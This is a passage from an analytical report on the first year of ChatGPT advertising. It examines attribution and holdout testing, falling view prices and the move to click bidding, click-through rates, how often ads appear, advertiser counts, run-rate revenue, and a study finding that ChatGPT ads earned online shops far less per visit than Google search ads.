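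Conversions take another 24 to 48 hours to appear, and by default OpenAI records each one by the date of the ad, not the purchase. If somebody clicks on 1 October and buys on 20 October, the sale appears under 1 October. Recent days therefore tend to look worse than older ones, and an advertiser that judges a new ad after three days may give up on it too soon. Ads Manager has an option to date conversions by purchase instead.

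### Which sales get credited

Attribution is a rule for deciding which ad gets credit for a sale. Ads Manager uses last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit to the most recent qualifying ad. Advertisers can count sales up to 7, 14 or 30 days after a click. They can also include view-through conversions, which are purchases people make within a day of being shown an ad they didn't click. If both a click and a view qualify, the click gets the credit.

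OpenAI has changed what it counts in its main total, the Conversions column. When it introduced view-through conversions in August, it left them out of that column, and its pixel documentation still describes them as separate. The *Measure Results* page now says the column includes them when the one-day option is on. A campaign with 60 sales after clicks and 20 after views would have shown 60 conversions under the August rule and would show 80 under the current one. An advertiser comparing the two periods could easily mistake the higher total for better results.

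View-through credit also depends on how OpenAI counts views. If a card that nobody scrolled to counts as an impression, the ad could get credit for purchases by people who never saw it.

Separate reports can count the same sale twice. If a customer clicks a ChatGPT ad on Monday and a Google ad on Wednesday, then buys on Thursday, OpenAI and Google may each claim the sale. The Google Analytics link described in *GA4 Data For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) lets advertisers compare these figures. In exchange, advertisers give OpenAI aggregate reports that include their purchase revenue from other traffic sources, which could show OpenAI how much they earn from ads on competing platforms.

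### Which sales the ads caused

Even a perfect record of clicks and purchases would not show what would have happened without the ads, but a holdout test can estimate that. In a hypothetical test, OpenAI randomly divides 200,000 users whose conversations suit a shop's ad into two equal groups, and only one group can see the ad.

| | Ad on | Ad off |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Purchases | 120 | 100 |
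| Purchases credited by Ads Manager | 60 | 0 |

The estimated incremental sales are 120 − 100, or 20. The report attributes 60 sales to the ads, which is higher than the estimate because many of the people who clicked would have bought anyway. If the ads cost $6,000 and the shop makes $150 on each sale before advertising costs, the report implies a profit of 60 × $150 − $6,000, or $3,000. The test's estimate implies a loss of $3,000, because 20 × $150 is only $3,000.

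The test is too small to be sure of this, because purchases vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is about √(120 + 100), or 15 purchases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to 49. The ads may have caused no sales, and even 49 is fewer than the report attributes to them. With ten times as many users and the same purchase rates, the estimate would be 200 extra sales, with an interval of about 108 to 292, while the report would show 600 sales attributed to the ads. Incrementality is expensive to measure when purchases are rare and effects are small, because the test needs many users.

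Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. Someone might read the card without clicking, then buy through a web search a week later. The click report and the one-day view window would both miss that sale, but a holdout test that ran long enough would include it.

When the pixel arrived, Digiday noted that OpenAI lacked the incrementality tests and outside tools that advertisers use to check Google's and Meta's numbers. In October, OpenAI said it was working with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic to "explore" geographic experiments. Its help pages say that some partners can measure incrementality but don't describe a built-in test that withholds ads from randomly chosen users.

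In a geographic experiment, a shop runs ads in some regions and not in others, then compares total sales. This needs no cookies or data from conversations, and OpenAI already offers geographic targeting, so an advertiser could run one itself. But regions differ, and their sales fluctuate. If a region's weekly sales normally vary by 5%, a campaign that raises them by 1% will be hard to detect without many regions or several months of data.

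Advertisers should also check which method a published result used. OpenAI's October examples included a favourable cost per sale for WeightWatchers, measured by attribution, and a sales increase that WorkMagic reported for the wellness brand Dose. Rijo (2026) notes in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* that the WeightWatchers figure was published without the spend, the dates or the number of conversions, so outsiders can't tell how precise it is. Even with those details, the figure would reflect only the sales credited to the ads.

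## Prices, click rates and ad frequency observed since launch

One advertiser's good result, such as WeightWatchers', is hard to judge without knowing what other advertisers pay or how often people click. OpenAI has not published an average price, click-through rate or performance benchmark for ChatGPT ads. Information about the market comes from press reports, advertisers who have shared their results, and companies that monitor ChatGPT's answers.

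### How the price of a view fell

The launch price of about $60 per thousand views (CPM) lasted only a few weeks. On 27 March, StackAdapt, a technology company that sells ChatGPT ads, showed selected buyers a sales deck with CPMs as low as $15, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. By mid-April, about ten weeks after launch, some advertisers were paying as little as $25. The Keyword reported CPMs of $15 to $40 depending on the category, with some partners paying $25 to $35.

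| Date in 2026 | Price or terms | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | $60 CPM, $200,000 minimum | Press reports; OpenAI confirmed only the minimum |
| 27 March | CPMs from $15 | Leaked StackAdapt sales deck |
| Mid-April | CPMs of $15 to $40, $50,000 minimum | Press reports |
| Mid-April | Bids of $3 to $5 per click | Screenshots of Ads Manager |
| 5 May | Click bidding, no minimum | OpenAI |
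| September | $3 to $22 per click | Results that advertisers shared |

Reports usually say the price fell from $60 to $25, a 58% drop, which compares the standard launch price with the lowest price some buyers got. For a partner paying $35, the drop was 42%. The $15 in the deck was an asking price, and may also be the source of the low end of The Keyword's range.

The $25 figure continued to appear after April. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) used it in late June when describing OpenAI's first appearance at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, but that isn't evidence of what views cost in June.

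### From views to clicks

From mid-April, pilot advertisers could pay by the click. Quartz reported that Digiday's screenshots of Ads Manager showed bids of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI announced click bidding publicly on 5 May and continued to sell ads by the view.

Advertisers switched quickly to buying by the click. In June, OpenAI said click buying already made up most spending, according to Digital Applied (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI said click and outcome bidding accounted for "the majority of campaigns".

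The August statement is less informative than it seems because "the majority" could mean 51% or 95%, and counting campaigns gives a local shop's $500 test the same weight as a national Ford campaign. The June statement is more useful because it is about money, but it reached the public second-hand and without a percentage.

Even so, the two statements agree that impression pricing, at first the only option, became a minority choice within months.

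Many advertisers no longer choose a price per click either. In August, OpenAI made a strategy called Maximize results the default for eligible new ad groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*. The strategy sets and adjusts bids automatically and doesn't guarantee a particular cost per click. An advertiser who wants a firm limit has to switch back to manual bidding.

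### How often people click

The most widely quoted early click-through rate for ChatGPT ads is 0.91%, which articles usually compare with 6.4% for Google search. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* traces the 0.91% to a single client of Adthena, though it has been presented as the rate for all ChatGPT ads, and the 6.4% is a benchmark for that client's sector.

Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a panel of users, has broader data. In early May, it put the overall CTR at 0.68%, with 1% for the top quarter and a peak of 5.4%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026). Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* later reported that the CTR fell from 0.68% in May to 0.50% in June.

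The CTR may not have fallen. Near Media's *ChatGPT Ads, Claude Goes Local, AI Ranking Factors, Google's 91% Ad Revenue* shows that the May report also contained a median CTR of 0.50%. A few large advertisers with popular ads can lift the overall rate well above the median, because the overall rate counts every impression equally while the median describes a typical advertiser. If the June figure is also a median, the median didn't change. Similarweb's article doesn't specify which it is or give a sample size.

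The best-documented test is from SE Ranking, which makes software for search marketers. Deda (2026), in *How to advertise on ChatGPT*, reports that the company's ads got 97,131 impressions and 1,263 clicks between 3 and 15 June in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That is a click-through rate of 1.30%. Accounting only for random variation, the true rate would be between about 1.23% and 1.37%.

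The break-even formula converts these click rates into prices.

| CTR | Cost per click at a $60 CPM | Cost per click at a $25 CPM | Effective CPM at $3 to $5 per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% (Similarweb, June) | $12.00 | $5.00 | $15 to $25 |
| 0.68% (Similarweb, May) | $8.82 | $3.68 | $20 to $34 |
| 0.91% (Adthena's client) | $6.59 | $2.75 | $27 to $46 |
| 1.30% (SE Ranking) | $4.62 | $1.92 | $39 to $65 |

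At the launch price, advertisers with any of the three lower click rates paid more than $6 per click. At April's price of $25, clicks cost between $2.75 and $5 at those click rates, close to advertisers' first click bids of $3 to $5.

Switching to per-click pricing could not by itself have restored the revenue OpenAI lost as CPMs fell, because $3 to $5 per click brought in about as much per thousand views as the reduced CPMs did. This weakens The Next Web's explanation that falling CPMs had made the impression model unsustainable for OpenAI. The switch could still help by attracting new buyers. Quartz noted that companies that judge ads by their results, which account for most digital advertising, had stayed out because they didn't want to pay for views.

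### What advertisers paid for clicks

By September, several advertisers had shared enough detail to calculate an effective CPM. Most of these results come from Search Engine Journal's article. Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) adds a campaign that the agency GrowthLine ran for a client, with 314 clicks on about 46,000 impressions.

| Campaign | Spend | CTR | Cost per click | Effective CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
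| SE Ranking | About $4,000 | 1.30% | $3.16 | $41 |
| Online shop, run by Common Thread Collective | $9,620 | 0.94% | $4.41 | $41 |
| GrowthLine's client | $2,550 | 0.7% | $8.12 | $55 |
| Business-to-business campaign, run by Floyd Blaikie's team | C$7,000 | 0.7% | $9.29 | $64 |
| Hostinger, a web-hosting company | Nearly $70,000 | Not given | Not given | Above $65 |

Blaikie's prices may be in Canadian dollars, which would make them lower in US dollars. Otherwise, these advertisers paid at least $41 per thousand views, well above the $25 widely reported in April. Hostinger paid more than the launch price.

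The first two rows show why cost per click alone is misleading. The online shop paid 40% more per click than SE Ranking, but both paid about $41 per thousand views because SE Ranking's ads got more clicks per view. An auction that ranks ads by expected revenue per view would tend to produce this result, although two campaigns are too few to show that OpenAI's auction works this way.

At $25 per thousand views and the same CTRs, SE Ranking would have paid $1.92 per click instead of $3.16, and GrowthLine's client about $3.66 instead of $8.12. Perhaps $25 was never available in their categories, or it was gone by summer. Most of the campaigns were also for software or business services, where one new customer can be worth a lot. Similarweb found that eight of the ten largest US advertisers in June were in these fields, so competition for conversations about them was probably stronger than average.

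Some advertisers reported only the cost per click. Synter spent $4,429 and paid $9.89 per click on average. Its clicks cost $5.10 in Britain, $10.62 in the United States, $17.59 in Australia and $22.89 in New Zealand. The top of the "$3 to $22" range therefore comes from the few clicks one company got in a small market.

*Should You Advertise on ChatGPT?* (LeClear, 2026) reports 92 clicks for $1,000 at an average of $13 per click, but those totals work out to about $11 per click. One larger account paid $1.72 per click, below the usual range.

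A company's results can also vary a lot within one test. SE Ranking set maximum bids of $3 to $4 in all eight of its ad groups, yet two groups received half the impressions. One ad for software developers reached a CTR of 1.81% on 11,074 impressions. CTRs also differ by market. In *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*, Southern (2026) reported that CTRs in Similarweb's panel were above 1% in four markets but not in the United States.

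Poor matching of ads to prompts may lower the average. In a separate study of 50,006 commercial prompts, SE Ranking found that 14.35% of ads were no closer in topic to the user's prompt than randomly paired ads.

### How often ads appear

In late March, a Wired journalist spent a week asking ChatGPT 500 questions on its mobile app. *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* reports that about one in five questions in a new conversation produced an ad. The questions were loosely based on OpenAI's account of what people use ChatGPT for, so they probably reflected ordinary use better than a list of shopping questions would.

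Wired called these "rough tests". If all 500 questions opened new conversations, the margin of error from random variation would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is that one person's app may not show ads as often as other people's. Questions that open new conversations also miss the ads that appear later in them. In Similarweb's data, 66% of ads came after the second prompt or later.

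The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a much higher figure in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), which covers about two weeks of July data from the prompts Seer tracks for clients. Ads appeared in 77% of responses and in 96 of 97 client workspaces. Seer first published a share of 7.1% for its earliest data, then revised it to 38%. It also said the share grew by 34 percentage points to reach 77%, but the increase from 38% is 39 points.

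Seer's clients want to know how ChatGPT answers questions about their industries, so the agency tracks prompts that advertisers are likely to want. About 55% of the ads it recorded were on prompts where someone was evaluating or comparing options. If a fifth of all questions resembled Seer's prompts and had ads 77% of the time, and the rest had ads 5% of the time, about 19% of all questions would have ads. Seer's 77% figure could therefore be accurate for its clients and still be about four times the overall rate.

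Adthena's figures are harder to reconcile. PPC Land (2026) points out that the company reported ads on 4.47% of US queries for March to May and 24.7% for one week in July, but did not explain how much of the increase came from a change in method. The table includes both figures.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Share with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | Late March | Questions in new conversations | About 20% |
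| Adthena | March to May | US queries | 4.47% |
| Similarweb | May | US desktop responses | 14% |
| Evertune | 21 May to 8 June | Prompts in 12 product categories | About 12.5% |
| Similarweb | June | US desktop responses | 26% |
| Adthena | 13 to 20 July | US queries | 24.7% |
| Seer Interactive | July | Prompts tracked for clients | 77% |

Similarweb's two figures are the best evidence of growth because they come from the same panel. The opening sentence of its article gives 26% for both months, but the rest gives 14% for May. Search Engine Land reported that SE Ranking's study found ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts, which is close to Similarweb's 26%.

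Monitoring can also miss ads entirely. Adthena found none in 169,560 British checks in June, although ads had launched in Britain on 6 June. Averages can hide large differences between subjects. In Adthena's spring data, ads appeared on 12.41% of US logistics queries and 6.55% of US retail and fashion queries.

### How many companies advertise

OpenAI had several hundred advertisers in late March. The market-data company Sensor Tower counted more than 1,400 US brands that advertised on ChatGPT between 10 February and 24 May, according to The AI Ad Economy's *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch*. That was about 1% of the brands that advertised online in the same period.

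*ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that Adthena counted 1,082 brands advertising on ChatGPT across the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU in June, 3,741 in July and 6,333 in August. The investment research firm New Street Research estimated about 20,000 advertisers at the end of August and 60,000 by early October. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that it had 100,000 advertisers, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026).

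Adthena's figures conflict here too. PPC Land (2026) reported that the company's weekly index found 7,378 advertisers in the week of 13 to 20 July alone, nearly twice the 3,741 on its list for the whole month. The index's wider country coverage can't fully explain the gap, because PPC Land reported elsewhere that 60.1% of the advertisers in the index were in the United States. That is about 4,430 advertisers, more than the monthly list counted in all its markets.

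Outside monitors probably find fewer advertisers than OpenAI does. They see only the ads shown in response to their own prompts, so they can easily miss a plumber who advertises in one city. OpenAI presumably counts advertiser accounts, and its total may include companies that spent very little. The monitors' counts are better for showing growth than for estimating the total.

### Run rate and revenue

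OpenAI reports its advertising income as an annualized run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. The $1 billion rate it announced on 31 August means ads were bringing in about $2.7 million a day, not that OpenAI had collected $1 billion. Von Hoffman notes that OpenAI provided no evidence for the figure.

Axios wrote in May that OpenAI had reportedly "banked over $100 million" in the pilot's first six weeks, but PPC Land explains that this was an annualized figure. Even at an annual rate of $100 million from the first day, six weeks would have brought in only about $11.5 million.

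According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, and Barclays forecast $2.4 billion. If ads had earned revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion since launch, they would have brought in about $560 million by the end of August. OpenAI would then have needed an average annualized rate of about $5.8 billion over the last four months of the year to reach $2.5 billion.

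EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that OpenAI's 2026 ad target had become "all but impossible" (*ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). But EMARKETER's own *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within* suggested that rapid growth and holiday spending could bring the target closer.

Later figures support Elliott. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the $2 billion rate dates from mid-November, revenue rose steadily between the reported figures, and the $3 billion rate holds through December, ads will earn roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. The run rate is above $2.5 billion, but revenue for the year will almost certainly be far below that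 amount. The $3 billion rate may not last, since Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

### Why the view price fell

Revenue grew tenfold between late March and August even though the price per view fell, so OpenAI must have been selling many more views. A $100 million run rate at a $60 CPM requires about 4.6 million views a day, while a $1 billion run rate at a $25 CPM requires about 110 million.

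More ad space is therefore a plausible reason for the lower price. The Keyword reported that impressions rose by about 600% from early to mid-March, shortly before the first reports of discounts. But some categories had too little ad space, which should have kept prices up. Mindgruve's *30 days on ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that during the closed test from February to April, OpenAI warned an agency that it couldn't spend the agency's whole order because traffic in certain categories was too low.

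Demand was also weak at the launch price of $60 per thousand views. The Keyword mentions a large advertiser that spent only 3% of its $250,000 budget over several weeks because it couldn't measure the results. That is $7,500, or about 125,000 views. Other companies that judge ads by sales had the same reason to limit their spending.

A shift towards cheaper categories can't explain most of the fall in prices, because if the most expensive category cost $40 in April, even that was a third below the launch price. Differences between categories do help explain why some buyers paid $25 and others $35.

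The price probably fell mainly because a launch premium ended. OpenAI set the $60 price before it had any results and offered it to a small group of large brands, some of which may have been willing to pay extra to be first. Around the time the price fell, it also cut the minimum to $50,000, which opened the test to companies with less money for experiments. Weak demand is part of the same explanation, because a seller can keep charging a premium as long as enough buyers accept it.

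If extra ad space had been the main cause of the earlier price drop, prices should have kept falling as ads became more common. Similarweb found that the share of responses with ads nearly doubled between May and June, yet SE Ranking paid the equivalent of $41 per thousand views in June, and other advertisers reported higher prices by September. These are mostly software and business advertisers, so views may have become cheaper for other kinds of advertisers. For this group, there is no sign that the April discounts continued into the click auction.

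## What the ads earned for online shops

Whether $3 or $9 is a reasonable price for a click depends on what the visitor then buys. The largest study of this is *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper, still under review, by the marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser (Vienna University of Economics and Business) and Christian Schulze (Frankfurt School of Finance & Management).

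The paper contains two analyses. The first compares what shops earned from visitors who clicked a ChatGPT ad with what they earned from visitors who clicked a Google search ad. This comparison is descriptive, so it can't show why one group bought more than the other. The second uses the order in which OpenAI launched ads in different countries to estimate how the ads affected the visitors ChatGPT sends to shops for free.

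### What a visit was worth

The ad comparison covers 387 websites, 102 of which had complete revenue data. It includes only visits from the United States (Rijo, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, 2026). The table shows the main results (Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money*, 2026).

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
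|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

If the first two rows describe the same visits, the average order was about $240 after a ChatGPT ad ($0.89 ÷ 0.0037) and $209 after a Google ad. ChatGPT ads earned less per visit because a smaller share of visitors bought something.

The last row also depends on the price of a click. Kaiser and Schulze used $1.72 for ChatGPT, the price paid by the largest publicly known account. Dividing the $0.89 in revenue per visit by that price gives a return of $0.52 per dollar spent. The Google figures imply a price of about $0.72 per click ($2.45 ÷ $3.40). A Google visit therefore brought in 2.8 times as much revenue and cost less than half as much, so Google's return was 6.6 times as high.

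These returns are revenue, not profit. A shop that keeps 30% of its revenue after paying for the goods would make $1.02 from the $3.40, so it would barely cover its Google ads. At $0.52 per ad dollar, a shop would lose money even if its goods cost nothing, unless the new customers came back and bought more.

The paper also calculates a parity price of about $0.26 ($0.89 ÷ $3.40), the price per click at which ChatGPT ads would match Google's return. At an illustrative click-through rate of 1%, a thousand views would be worth $2.60 (1,000 × 0.01 × $0.26). The launch price of $60 per thousand views was 23 times as high, and the $25 that some advertisers paid in April was almost ten times as high. At the launch price, about 23% of views would have had to lead to a click for a shop to match Google's return.

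### How much depends on one account's price

The revenue figure comes from many shops, but the $1.72 comes from a single account, which may not belong to any of those shops. The next table shows what $0.89 per visit would mean at other prices.

| Price per click | Revenue per ad dollar | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $3.40 | Parity with Google |
| $0.89 | $1.00 | Revenue equals ad spending |
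| $1.72 | $0.52 | Largest publicly known account |
| $3.16 | $0.28 | SE Ranking's test |
| $4.41 | $0.20 | Online shop run by Common Thread Collective |

The account paid less than most advertisers that have shared their results, so ChatGPT ads would look worse at a more typical price. Many of those advertisers sell software or business services, and the shops in the study may have paid less than they did. But to match Google's return, the shops' clicks would have had to cost about $0.26, which is 85% less than $1.72.

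The parity price also assumes that a shop's next dollar at Google would earn the average of $3.40. Shops usually buy the most profitable searches first, so the next dollar may earn less. If it earned $2, a ChatGPT click would be worth $0.89 ÷ $2, or about $0.45, to that shop, which is still well below any price in the reports.

The parity price does not predict what clicks will cost, because a software company that earns thousands of dollars from a new customer can outbid a shop for the same conversation. If clicks are worth only $0.26 to shops, many shops will probably leave the auction, while others keep buying only the conversations that suit them best.

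### Why most shops sold nothing

Among the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% had no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. This may mostly reflect how few clicks each shop bought, rather than a separate failure of the ads. At a conversion rate of 0.37%, the chance that 100 clicks produce no sale is 0.9963^100, or 69%.

| Clicks | Chance of no sale at 0.37% | Chance of no sale at 1.17% |
|---|---|---|
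| 50 | 83% | 56% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 500 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Almost zero |

If every shop had received 54 clicks and converted at the average rate, about 82% would have sold nothing. A shop that stops after 50 clicks without a sale has learned very little, because even at Google's conversion rate, 50 clicks would produce no sales more than half the time.

The 82% makes the averages less precise, because all the revenue came from about 18 shops. If each had made just one sale, the fewest possible, the true conversion rate would be between about 0.2% and 0.6%, allowing only for chance. Even the upper end is half of Google's rate, so ChatGPT's lower conversion rate is unlikely to be due to chance, although differences between shops add some uncertainty.

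Revenue per visit is less certain because orders differ in size. If the shops made 18 sales averaging $240, one more order, for a $2,000 sofa, would raise revenue per visit from $0.89 to about $1.30. The shops may well have made many more sales, in which case a single order would matter less.

### Purchases the data may miss

The sales data come from the shops' Google Analytics accounts, which record how visitors reach a website and what they buy. Such data usually credit a sale to the last click before it. Kaiser and Schulze (2026), who used the same kind of data in an earlier study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, warn that this understates the contribution of channels where people mainly discover products.

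A hiker planning a five-day trip might click a ChatGPT ad, look at the boots and leave. If the hiker searches Google for the shop a week later, clicks the shop's ad and buys, Google gets credit for the sale. This makes ChatGPT ads look less valuable and Google ads more valuable, even though the Google ad may only have helped the hiker find a shop they had already chosen.

The comparison also can't include the effect of seeing an ad without clicking it, because there is no visit to record. A holdout test could measure both effects, and no amount of click data can replace it.

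These omissions would have to be very large to close the gap. At $1.72 per click, ChatGPT ads would need about $5.60 in uncredited sales for every $1 in credited sales to match Google's return. At $0.72 per click, the implied price of a Google click, they would need about $1.75.

Visits in Google Analytics can also differ from the clicks OpenAI bills for. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* quotes Nicholas Verity, who runs the marketing agency Cleverly. OpenAI reported 57 clicks on his campaign, while Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. If that ratio were typical, $0.89 per visit would be about $0.31 per billed click, and the return at $1.72 per click would fall from $0.52 to $0.18 per dollar spent.

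One small campaign may not be typical. OpenAI also says that analytics software may count its ad-review crawlers as paid traffic, which would make the recorded revenue per visit too low. If crawlers made a tenth of the recorded visits, real visitors would have brought in an average of $0.99 each.

The timing of the data may also have lowered the results for ChatGPT ads. The data end on 22 August, and OpenAI introduced its conversion pixel only in May and conversion-optimized bidding in June. Many of the visits therefore came from campaigns with little or no sales data to learn from, while shops have had years to improve their Google campaigns. The results cover the first half-year of ChatGPT ads and may not hold for December.

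### Who supplied the data

The market-intelligence company Grips Intelligence gave the researchers the data for free. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* states that Kaiser was also a Grips employee, and that Grips paid for computing and gave technical advice. It also states that Grips had no role in the research questions, methods or text, and no interest in making any platform look better or worse.

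Grips has no obvious reason to favour Google over OpenAI. It could benefit from publicity, but a striking result in either direction would bring that. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it contains only shops whose accounts Grips can use. Another company with its own sales data, such as Adobe, could check the result by separating paid and unpaid visits from ChatGPT.

### Other advertisers and OpenAI's examples

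PPC Land's *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* reports Adthena's estimate that retail accounted for 39% of ChatGPT ads. For many advertisers outside retail, a conversion is a sign-up or an enquiry, and its value may not be known for months.

The evidence from those advertisers is thin. Localogy reports that GrowthLine's client paid $2,550 per lead, meaning a potential customer who gets in touch. The whole campaign cost $2,550, so its 314 clicks produced one lead. If one in five leads became a customer, the client would pay $12,750 per customer, which could be affordable for a large business contract but far too much for most other products. One lead is too few to estimate with any confidence how often clicks become leads.

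Verity's campaign had no conversions. But with only 20 visits, even a company that converts 5% of its visitors would have a 36% chance of getting none.

OpenAI's own examples are much more favourable. Besides WeightWatchers and Dose, they include an advertiser with a 3x return. If that means $3 in revenue per ad dollar, it is close to the average for Google in the study and almost six times the average for ChatGPT.

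Such a result is consistent with the poor average. Suppose all 102 shops had the same number of visits and paid $1.72 for each. Since 18% of them made all the sales, those shops would have earned $0.89 ÷ 0.18, or $4.94 per visit, a 2.9x return. The successful shops probably had more visits than the rest, so their real return was probably lower. Even so, a seller with thousands of advertisers can easily find some with a 3x return, and a new advertiser can't judge from the example how likely it is to be one of them.

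### Why unpaid links did better

ChatGPT also sends people to shops through unpaid links in its answers. Von Hoffman reports that, before ads were introduced, 2.21% of these visits led to a purchase, six times the rate for ads. The low rate for ads is therefore not typical of all visitors from ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* covers 973 websites from August 2024 to July 2025, including more than 50,000 purchases by shoppers who followed unpaid ChatGPT links. Its main analysis uses the last six months of that period and adjusts for differences between websites, devices and months.

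In that analysis, visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links were more likely to buy than visitors from social media ads, but less likely than visitors from any other channel. Compared with ChatGPT visitors, the odds of a purchase were about 13% higher for visitors from unpaid search results and 45% higher for visitors from search ads. The gap was smaller for complicated products, such as vehicles and business services, where a long comparison helps the buyer more. On websites selling those products, ChatGPT visitors converted better than visitors from unpaid search.

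The study's totals also allow a rough comparison with social media ads, which brought in about $0.43 per visit, half as much as ChatGPT ads did in 2026. The two figures cover different years, shops and countries, but they suggest that ChatGPT ads compare better with Meta's ads than with Google's. Advertisers accept low revenue per visit on social media partly because they also value the views.

Unpaid ChatGPT traffic seems to have improved since. Its unadjusted conversion rate in the earlier study was about 1.1%, compared with 2.21% in the new one. Adobe, which also tracks retail websites, found in early 2025 that visitors from AI services converted 9% less often than other visitors. By September 2026, they converted 90% more often and brought in 83% more revenue per visit at US retailers.

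Adobe's figures cover traffic from AI services broadly and compare it with all other traffic, not with Google search ads. They are still useful because they are consistent in direction with Kaiser and Schulze's 2.21%. A retailer that buys ChatGPT ads after reading about valuable "AI traffic" may be disappointed, since the high value seems to come from unpaid links.

Several differences could explain why the ads do worse. A link usually appears because the user wants a product and ChatGPT has suggested it. An ad can appear when the user doesn't want to buy anything, and SE Ranking found that about one in seven ads was no closer to the user's prompt than a random ad. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans see links but not ads, and they may have more money to spend. The period before ads also included Christmas shopping, while the ad visits were between February and August, but Christmas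 alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

### Whether ads reduced unpaid visits

The second analysis covers 1,898 online shops with about $16 billion in annual sales and nearly 10 billion visits over 60 weeks. It tests whether ChatGPT sent fewer people to shops through unpaid links after it began showing ads in a country.

The study used the 27 EU countries as a control group. ChatGPT use was changing everywhere, so simply comparing the numbers before and after the launch would be misleading. Ads reached nine countries between February and August, but didn't appear in the EU until 24 August, two days after the data end.

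They also compared unpaid ChatGPT visits with unpaid Google visits to the same website, from the same country and on the same type of device. If a shop holds a sale in Canada, both kinds of visits should rise, so the sale doesn't distort the result. In an invented example, a shop gets these weekly visits from unpaid links:

| | Before ads in Canada | After ads in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, from ChatGPT | 1,000 | 1,023 |
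| Canada, from Google | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| EU, from ChatGPT | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| EU, from Google | 10,000 | 10,000 |

ChatGPT visits from the EU rose by 10%, while Google visits stayed the same. Without ads, the shop would have expected the same 10% rise in Canada, from 1,000 ChatGPT visits to 1,100. It got 1,023, which is 7% fewer than expected.

Because the launch was staggered, comparing one launch country with another could also be misleading. If Canada's visits were still declining in June, comparing Japan with Canada would hide part of any decline in Japan. The researchers therefore used the Sun-Abraham estimator, which compares each group of countries only with the EU.

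Ads reduced visits from unpaid ChatGPT links by an estimated 6% to 8%. The remaining visitors bought at the same rate as before, so the lost visits don't seem to have come mainly from the keenest buyers. If order sizes also stayed the same, shops lost about 6% to 8% of their sales from those links.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of paid visits, but it assumes that ChatGPT and Google visits would have followed the same pattern in the EU and elsewhere without ads. That assumption would fail if, for example, OpenAI had introduced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in the United States first, because American users would then have had less need to visit shops even without ads. The ad launches in eight other countries make such a coincidence less likely, but Brazil and Mexico had ads for less than three weeks before the data end.

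The size of the effect in the first few months is also hard to explain. Adthena estimated that only 4.47% of US queries had ads from March to May. If unpaid links were spread evenly across queries, ads could have reduced visits by at most 4.47%, even if nobody who saw an ad clicked an unpaid link. By July, when Adthena found ads on 24.7% of queries, people would have had to click 28% fewer unpaid links in conversations with ads to cause a 7% decline.

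Shopping conversations probably contained more links and more ads, which would make a larger effect possible. Alternatively, most of the decline may have come in the summer, or ads may have made some people use ChatGPT less for shopping.

The loss is small for a typical shop. In the earlier study, unpaid ChatGPT visits were less than 0.2% of all traffic. A shop with a million visits a year would have had fewer than 2,000 from ChatGPT, so a 6% to 8% drop would mean losing fewer than 160 visits. The share has probably grown since, but unpaid ChatGPT links still matter far less to most shops than Google does.

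However, replacing the lost visits with ads would be expensive. A shop that loses 70 unpaid visits loses about 1.5 sales at a conversion rate of 2.21%. It would need about 420 ad visits to make up those sales, and at $1.72 per click they would cost about $720.

### Whether users trust ChatGPT less

Schulze warns that more advertising could undermine users' trust. The decline in visits doesn't show that this has happened, because users who trust ChatGPT as much as before may click the ad instead of the link. Others may dislike the ads but keep following the links.

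OpenAI's statement that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" is therefore compatible with the study. But OpenAI made that statement in March, about six weeks after the US launch, when ads were still rare and ran only in the US. Without published measurements, outsiders can't tell whether trust held up as ads became more common.

OpenAI could answer the question with a holdout test lasting several months, comparing free users with and without ads on how often they return, ask about products and follow unpaid links.

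### Whether ads can pay for free ChatGPT

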